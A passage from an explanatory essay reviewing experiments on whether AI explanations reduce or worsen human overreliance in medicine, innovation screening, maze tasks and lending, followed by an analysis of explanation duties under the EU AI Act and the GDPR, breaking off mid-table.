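According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the model that relied on age highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Despite this clear warning, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Fok and Weld had used almost the same case, a highlighted mark outside the lung, as an example of an explanation that should make a doctor suspicious. Jabbour says "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A doctor who sees colored vertebrae may not realize that the model based its prediction on them, or may assume that it found something there that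 people can't see.

Heatmaps could still have a worthwhile benefit when a model is biased. In the experiment, they improved accuracy with biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased heatmaps may have lowered the clinicians' trust in the good ones, which would help explain why the gain with the standard model was so small. This is plausible, since each clinician saw both. The objection matters less for judging how explanations work in a hospital, where doctors will use both good and bad models and nobody will tell them which is which.

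### Explanations that argue for an answer

Unlike a tool that only highlights part of an image, a language model gives reasons, and these may sound equally good whether its answer is right or wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan, in their fourth to sixth year, whom the paper often calls physicians. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right prescription. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without an explanation, and could change their answer. The advice was right about 73 percent of the time. The students earned more for accurate answers, which gave them more reason to pay attention than a fixed fee would have.

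When the AI's advice was right, explanations raised the share of points students gave the correct drug from 87.4 to 93.7 percent. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered that share from 14.3 to 9.4 percent. Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points overall.

The researchers call this a paradox, but explanations would raise average accuracy even with a much worse AI. If they still raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, the AI would only have to be right more than 44 percent of the time. A hospital might still reasonably decide against explanations if the AI tends to be wrong about unusual patients and the wrong drug does those patients more harm.

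The study's best-known figure is that people treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Khanna and colleagues did not ask the students how accurate they thought the AI was. They worked it out from how far the students changed their minds, using Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If a student first gives a drug probability *p*, and an AI with accuracy *μ* then recommends it, the probability should become

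*pμ* / [*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4]

The 4 is there because a wrong recommendation could be for any of four other drugs. With *p* at 30 percent and *μ* at 73 percent, the student should end up at 82 percent. A student who ends up at 85 percent has behaved as if the AI were right 77 percent of the time.

By this measure, when the AI was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2 percent accurate, 15.2 points too high. But students who saw no explanations were already 10.9 points too high, so explanations added only 4.3 points. When the AI was wrong, students overestimated its accuracy by 6.2 points with explanations and 2.8 without. The formula also counts only the recommendation as new evidence. If an explanation reminds a student of a forgotten rule about cholesterol drugs, the student has a good reason to become more confident than the formula allows, so part of the 15.2 points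 may not be a mistake.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced performance by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. The researchers conclude that percentages made the harm worse, but the difference between the two losses is about half its margin of error, so it could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw percentages still gave the correct drug more points after wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation (11.6 percent compared with 7.3).

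#### Screening ideas for a competition

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written reasons on a real screening task. They had 228 evaluators decide which of 48 submissions to a global health competition should go through to the next round. The submissions had been sent to MIT Solve, which supports entrepreneurs working on social problems. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. The researchers collected 3,002 decisions.

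The researchers have described the results differently over time. The first version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, focused mainly on how often people followed the AI. Narratives made no difference for objective criteria, but for subjective ones, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than without one. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that AI recommendations led to better decisions than no AI help, whether or not they came with narratives, and that narratives were no better than recommendations alone.

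The newest version of the study reaches a more negative conclusion, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), that recommendations improve decision quality only when they come without narratives. Evaluators who saw narratives were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more ideas that an independent panel thought should advance. The researchers write that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

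Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time with either kind of help, while those without help made the same choice as the AI 54 percent of the time. Narratives therefore hardly changed overall agreement, and the harm came from which recommendations people followed.

All three versions describe the same 228 people, so the finding that narratives remove the benefit of AI advice probably depends on how the researchers analyzed the data. The more modest finding, that narratives are no better than bare recommendations, appears in both later versions and deserves more confidence. The researchers also measured quality by the opinion of four experts rather than by whether the ideas later worked, so an evaluator who disagreed with the experts may have been right, particularly about an unconventional idea.

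#### Citations as evidence

A system could instead show its sources and let the professional judge them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built such a system, CORA, for dermatology. It searches guidelines and a textbook, then answers from the passages it finds and cites them. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

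Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Everyone saw the citations, so the gain doesn't show that the citations helped. Part of it may have come from having a second chance at each question.

The table covers the cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
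|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Supporting citations seem to make physicians accept both good and bad advice, but the study doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't randomize the citations and each physician judged whether a passage was supporting after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing might have rated the passage generously and then switched to that answer, without the passage causing the switch. The researchers told physicians to judge the passages separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do that. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that would vary the citations independently of whether the answer is right.

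The physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations. In the table's cases, CORA was right 84 percent of the time when they saw support and 67 percent when they saw none. They made more mistakes by rejecting right advice (61) than by accepting wrong advice (17). They got 141 of these 219 cases right, and would have got 171 right by always accepting CORA's answer. That would give a hospital little reassurance, since physicians who always accept the answer provide no check on it.

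### Does expertise protect people?

Explanations mostly affect experts and other people in similar ways, which suggests that professionals don't see through bad explanations. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with people recruited online, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. In the MIT Solve experiment, 72 of the evaluators counted as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the organization. Lane and colleagues found that the AI influenced these experts about as much as it influenced the other 156 evaluators.

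Experts may still reach their decisions differently. In an interview for the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says that the experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, as if looking for proof, but usually ended up agreeing. As a result, the AI didn't save time. The first version of the study also found that evaluators who clicked more while considering advice to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with a narrative. Closer reading may have exposed weak reasons, or evaluators who already disagreed may have looked for evidence to support their view.

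Knowledge matters in another way, because someone who already has the right answer has more to lose. Khanna and colleagues' results look very different once the students are split by their first answer:

| Points given to the correct drug after the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student right, AI right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student wrong, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
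| Student right, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong, AI wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who were right at first gained almost nothing from explanations when the AI agreed with them, and lost 14.4 points when it disagreed. Students who were wrong at first gained nearly that much when the AI was right. Experienced doctors are more often right at first, so explanations like these could help them less than they help trainees, and harm them more. The researchers found a similar pattern when they divided the students by ability and confidence, although the groups they call experts were still students.

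Most of the damage came from the advice itself. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the right drug gave it only 35.7 percent of their points after the AI recommended another. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' accuracy likewise fell 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased predictions without explanations. Years of training evidently don't stop people from deferring to an AI, and an explanation has to overcome that deference before it can help anyone catch a mistake.

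### What a professional can check

The factory workers' results stand out from those of the radiologists and the medical students. The students' figures are the points they gave to the correct drug, while the figures for the other two groups are the share of decisions they got right.

| | AI right: without and with explanation | AI wrong: without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
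| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Medical students | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |

All three groups did better with explanations when the AI was right, but only the factory workers also did better when it was wrong. One likely reason is that they could check the explanation at a glance. Their heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. Fok and Weld think explanations need to allow this kind of verification. The ease of checking would also explain why people with no factory experience benefited almost as much.

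A radiologist can also look at the marked spot on an x-ray, but looking harder doesn't always settle whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a more difficult problem. They could see that the highlighted area was outside the lungs, but from this they could conclude only that the model's reason was bad. They still had to work out the patient's disease from the symptoms and laboratory results.

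Written reasons are even harder to check. In one of Khanna and colleagues' cases, the AI recommended a drug for a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack, and its explanation correctly repeated his cholesterol and triglyceride levels. A student could quickly confirm those numbers, but would have to answer the exam question to judge whether they called for that drug or the AI's second choice. Citations have the same weakness, because a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. When an AI calls a health project unoriginal, the user may have nothing to look up.

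This account fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it by varying how easy the same explanation was to check. The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. The factory's AI classified 97.5 percent of the boards correctly, its mistakes did not come from a built-in bias, and its heatmaps came from a method designed to find defects. The students' AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time and wrote fluent prose. Chanda and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which heatmaps made radiologists defer more quickly to both right and wrong diagnoses, so being able to look at the marked spot does not always keep people from accepting wrong advice.

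Explanations given to a loan officer fall between these cases. If the attribution chart highlights three late payments, the officer can look them up, much as a factory worker can look for a missing component. But the officer can't look up whether the applicant will default. The chart is therefore likely to be more useful for finding wrong data than wrong predictions.

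## Under what conditions do explanations help?

Vasconcelos and colleagues directly tested whether explanations reduce overreliance more when they are easier to check, in a series of experiments with mazes.

### When checking takes little effort

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a line through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

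The first experiment had 340 participants. On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the line as without it, probably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. The line also made no clear difference on mazes of 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected it to help. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits, and their answers were more accurate overall.

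Another 170 people got the route as written directions, such as "left, left, up", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the line, so the effort of following them seems to explain the difference. This comparison is a little weaker than the first, because the researchers recruited the group with directions separately instead of assigning people to the two formats at random.

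In a follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the line beyond the wall turned blue, and no one accepted a wrong exit. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that can detect a crossed wall can also identify the answer as wrong and withhold it.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In another, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for the line than for written directions. People therefore seem to have some sense of when an explanation will save them work.

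These experiments are good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance when it lets people verify the answer. Loan officers can verify only the data behind the score, but the bank could make that easier by linking each late payment in the chart to its record of it. The officer could then confirm all three in seconds.

### When people learn whether they were right

The maze participants also had the advantage of practicing first and finding out after each practice maze whether their answer was right. Most experiments don't offer practice with feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were correct. Only 10 of the studies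 gave such feedback.

Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback. As in the original meta-analysis, a negative number means that people working with an AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Studies | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
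| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Difference associated with feedback, where the AI gave explanations | 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.94 |

The clearest result is the loss in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The gain in studies that gave both is less certain because its interval includes zero. In studies where the AI gave explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. In studies where it gave none, the researchers found no evidence that feedback mattered.

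This pattern makes sense because an explanation shows an officer which factors the system used, and the outcome shows whether those factors were a good guide.

However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have used tasks at which people were better than the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues had found to matter a great deal. Only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed over time, so there is little direct evidence of learning. The estimates also don't isolate the benefit of explanations, because they compare the person and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone, not with people who saw the AI's advice without explanations.

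Feedback is hard to provide in lending, because a borrower may take years to default. The bank could still train officers on old loans by having them decide with the score and the chart, then telling them whether the borrower defaulted.

### When people have to think first

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making an explanation easier to check. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and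 its explanation immediately.

The simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. The table shows how well people identified it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. Going by the figures, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which canceled out most of the benefit. A bank might accept that tradeoff if a bad loan costs it far more than wrongly refusing a good borrower, but only for applications the system recommends approving. When the system wrongly recommends refusal, the applicant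 bears most of the harm.

People in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not trust them significantly less or want to use them significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) overstates these ratings when it cites the experiment as showing that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Significant dislike appeared only among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding mental work, and this half also benefited more from the designs. A bank might therefore get complaints about a helpful design from the officers it helps most.

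Later studies suggest that deciding first has a drawback, because people may then stick with their own wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages, and told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. People got 37.0 percent right alone and 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer, so they kept many wrong answers. The more confident they had been at first, the less likely they were to switch. These results fit the explanation that committing to an answer made people reluctant to change it, but the experiment can't show this because it had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately.

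Having people decide before they see an AI's advice does not reliably prevent overreliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged loan applications alone before seeing advice and explanations, but a later paper on fact-checking cites it as a study in which explanations led to overreliance.

An AI can also prompt people without telling them what to do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment with game players in which an AI either recommended an action or only signaled that a decision deserved more thought. The signals improved the immediate decision less than the recommendations did, but players made better moves afterwards. The bank's equivalent would be to flag an unusual application for the officer to examine closely, without recommending refusal.

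### What the explanation should contain

In a further stage of Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who had already seen the AI's answer saw either a written explanation or a heatmap and could change their answer again. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Similarly, an officer who felt surer after reading the explanation of a score would have no reason to think the decision had improved.

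Explanations worked much better on a different task. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right on 6 of 10 questions. Twenty people received each type of support.

| Support | Questions answered correctly | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
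| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On logic questions, people who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they outperformed the AI. This is one of the most favorable results for written explanations. The explanations probably helped because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers could check each step of the argument against the text. But each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total, and Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on similar questions.

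In a separate experiment with 100 people and the visual puzzles, no addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy. People corrected 37.5 percent of wrong answers when they saw the AI's probabilities and 16.2 percent when they read its explanations, but this difference could be due to chance, and the two groups used different AIs. Cohen and colleagues also calculated that using the AI's answer whenever the AI clearly favored one option, and the person's answer otherwise, would have raised the first group's accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent, a larger gain than any explanation produced on these puzzles.

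Some kinds of explanation can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0 percent of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5 percent when they saw which features had mattered, and 70.9 percent when the explanation was the outcome that the AI predicted. A predicted outcome gives people another reason to believe the advice but no way to test it.

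#### Explaining the system's doubts

Explaining an AI's uncertainty might make people more careful, even if explaining its verdict makes the verdict more persuasive. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who judged an AI's fact-checks of eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read which passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. For each claim, people chose either to use the AI's verdict or to ask for more research.

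| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Some people found the uncertainty explanations contradictory, so better-written ones might work better. The percentages had a clearer effect, with people using 62.6 percent of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 percent of low-certainty ones. This didn't help them in the study, because the researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was right equally often at both levels. In real use, relying more on high-certainty verdicts would help only if the system's certainty were a good guide to its accuracy.

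The documents seem to have mattered more than either explanation. People said they had used them in 67.8 percent of decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64 percent of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues conclude that easy access to evidence helps people judge AI advice. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how people would have done without the documents, because everyone had them. People also used the explanations in place of some of the evidence. Only 55 to 57 percent of those with explanations opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those without.

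#### Evidence instead of a verdict

Miller goes further and proposes evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against each option instead of giving a recommendation. An officer who knows about the applicant's new job could add it to the evidence for approval.

Warren and colleagues' experiment did not test evaluative AI, because their AI always gave a verdict, but their pilot sessions provide weak evidence about it. When they asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. They then changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim to draw attention back to the AI. Evaluative AI may well get people to think for themselves, but the loan officer has only four minutes per file. Removing the score would also lose any accuracy it adds, and that loss could be large if the system predicts defaults better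 than officers do.

### Whether people want to look

An explanation can't help someone who chooses not to see it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice using real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants were recruited online to act as loan officers. They saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI predicted a less than 10 percent chance of default for one borrower and a more than 90 percent chance for the other. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the borrower it rated safer, or approve both.

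The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's loan risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Participants who earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to want the scores and less likely to want the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In one version of the study that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose bonus was fixed.

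Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations, because those who learned that the AI penalized women or people who weren't white were more likely to override it, which put the bonus at risk. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* gives the bonuses as $1.00 for repayment and $0.50 fixed, so their size could also have played a part. But the gap nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), lists whether a phone number was odd or even as the substitute. People were apparently avoiding what they might learn about discrimination, not the effort of reading the explanation.

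In the maze experiments, a larger bonus made people more careful. A wrong exit cost them money, so they gained by catching the AI's mistakes. But people whose pay depended on loan repayment gained nothing by discovering that a profitable recommendation was unfair. A bank therefore can't rely on bonuses for good loans to encourage officers to look for discrimination.

Chan's other experiment comes closest to the officer's problem with the new job. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid, and said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was the reason for the AI's "high risk" label. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the label was based on the gap, they now had grounds to discount the label. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent.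 It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

Officers may make the same mistake. An officer who hears about a new job may feel that the news decides the case, but should first check whether short or unstable employment raised the score. If it did, the officer has a reason to discount part of the 31 percent, though the new job matters less if the late payments account for most of that figure.

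### What the bank could do

None of these experiments tested working loan officers, so every step in the table needs a trial at the bank.

| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Link each factor in the chart to the record behind it | Fairly good that easy checking reduces overreliance where people can verify the answer; for loans, it should help mainly with wrong data |
| Train officers on old loans and tell them how each one turned out | Suggestive only, because no study in the meta-regression varied feedback; old loans also include few of the applicants whom the bank usually refuses |
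| Ask for a provisional decision before showing the score | Fairly good that it reduces overreliance, but with no gain in overall accuracy |
| Ask what the officer knows that the form leaves out, then show whether the score already reflects it | Promising, because guidance made people value such explanations more; whether officers would make better loans is untested |
| Show explanations by default, and have someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment check for discrimination | Good that people avoid explanations when their pay depends on repayment; little evidence that making them look leads to fairer decisions |
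| Explain the system's uncertainty in words, or replace the score with evidence for and against | Weak: the uncertainty explanations made no clear difference, and the pilot sessions offer only a hint about evidence without a verdict |

The bank could start with the links and the training, since neither removes information that officers already have, and the links should save them time. A provisional decision would take some of the four minutes for each file, so it makes most sense for applications near the 25 percent limit, where the officer's own knowledge is most likely to change the result.

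## What explanations does EU law require?

The steps in that table are optional, but EU law requires the bank to give some explanations whether or not they improve decisions. Two laws matter for the loan. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over how organizations use their personal data. The officer needs to understand the score well enough to supervise the system, and the applicant needs to understand the refusal well enough to challenge it.

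### What the loan officer must receive

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, unless the system is used to detect fraud. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. In the loan case, the vendor that developed the system is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A bank that built its own system would be both.

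Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They have to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

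Article 13 is about understanding the output, which may not require understanding the model. The vendor of the network that gives no explanation could argue that an officer can interpret a score of 31 percent if the instructions define it as a probability of default, report how accurate such estimates have been, and list the kinds of applicant the tests left out. On this reading, the vendor would need neither a readable model nor a post-hoc explanation. On a stricter reading, the officer can't use the score appropriately without knowing what went into it, because the applicant's new job matters more if short employment raised the score. The article could support either reading, but the phrase "where applicable" suggests that legislators expected some systems to be unable to explain their outputs.

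Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
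- override the output or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker. It refers to interpretation tools only as an example, so a provider could comply without feature attributions, which are one such tool, if officers can interpret the output correctly in some other way.

The bank itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). It must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27). This assessment must cover how oversight will work and how people can complain. Most private companies are exempt from it, but companies that score people's credit must carry it out.

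### What the applicant can request under the AI Act

The bank must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system in her case. If it refuses her, she may also have a right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

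The bank might write that its software estimated a 31 percent risk of default, that it advises officers to refuse anyone above 25 percent, and that the officer considered the applicant's new job but had no proof of it. This explains the system's role, and the bank could write it without knowing how the model works. A chart of feature attributions alone would not be enough, because it leaves out what the officer did.

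It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the late payments and debts behind the score. The applicant could reasonably argue that they do, since telling her the score hardly explains the decision if the score largely settled it. If they do, the bank would need either a readable model or a post-hoc explanation, and Article 86 leaves it free to choose.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information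 about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the right existed. On the narrow view, the legislators could have put the right in Article 22 but didn't, so "logic involved" means only a general description of the system. It would then be enough for the bank to tell every applicant that it considers payment history and debts. On the broad view, people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the information must cover their own case.

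The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on how to interpret EU law, has since ruled in two cases about credit scores. The first concerned which decisions count as automated, and the second concerned what people are entitled to know about them.

#### When a score counts as a decision

The first case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and gives lenders the result. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency.

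Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, the court was concerned that a narrower interpretation would leave a gap in people's protection. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to decide how much the score had mattered in OQ's own case and whether any exception applied.

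The invented bank differs from SCHUFA because it uses its own system and an officer makes the final decision. But if its officers refuse nearly everyone above 25 percent, the applicant could argue that the decision is effectively automated. The bank's records would then be important evidence. Approving only 2 of every 100 applicants above the limit would look much more like automated decision-making than approving 30, although the court set no numerical threshold. Overreliance on the score could therefore affect both the bank's losses and its legal position.

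#### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what information people can request. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA had left this open. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

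An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU instead recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used. The agency can't refuse to explain because its calculations are too complicated. If the real assessment differed from the one she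 was shown, the agency has to explain the difference.

The court compared the words used for "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions put more emphasis on importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an accurate formula would not be enough if CK could not use it.

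They also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result, which is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in 2017. The loan applicant's bank could tell her that one late payment instead of three would have brought her score down to 22 percent. That alone may not be enough, because she wouldn't learn that the system also used her debts. It would be safer to give her a list of the data used and two or three counterfactuals, which the bank could produce even for a black-box model.

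The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, which the EU expert group's 2019 Guidelines did not clearly do. A network that gives fluent but false reasons would not meet this requirement. The court did not say how to test faithfulness, and an applicant usually can't test it from the explanation alone.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

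#### How the rights fit together

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the score effectively decided the refusal, the applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR. If the officer really made the decision, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 would fill much of the gap.

| Provision | What it provides | Readable model required? | Post-hoc explanation required for a black box? |
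|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank gets a system whose output it can interpret, with instructions | No | Unclear; good instructions might be enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The officer can understand, question and override the output | No | No, if the officer can interpret the output by other means |
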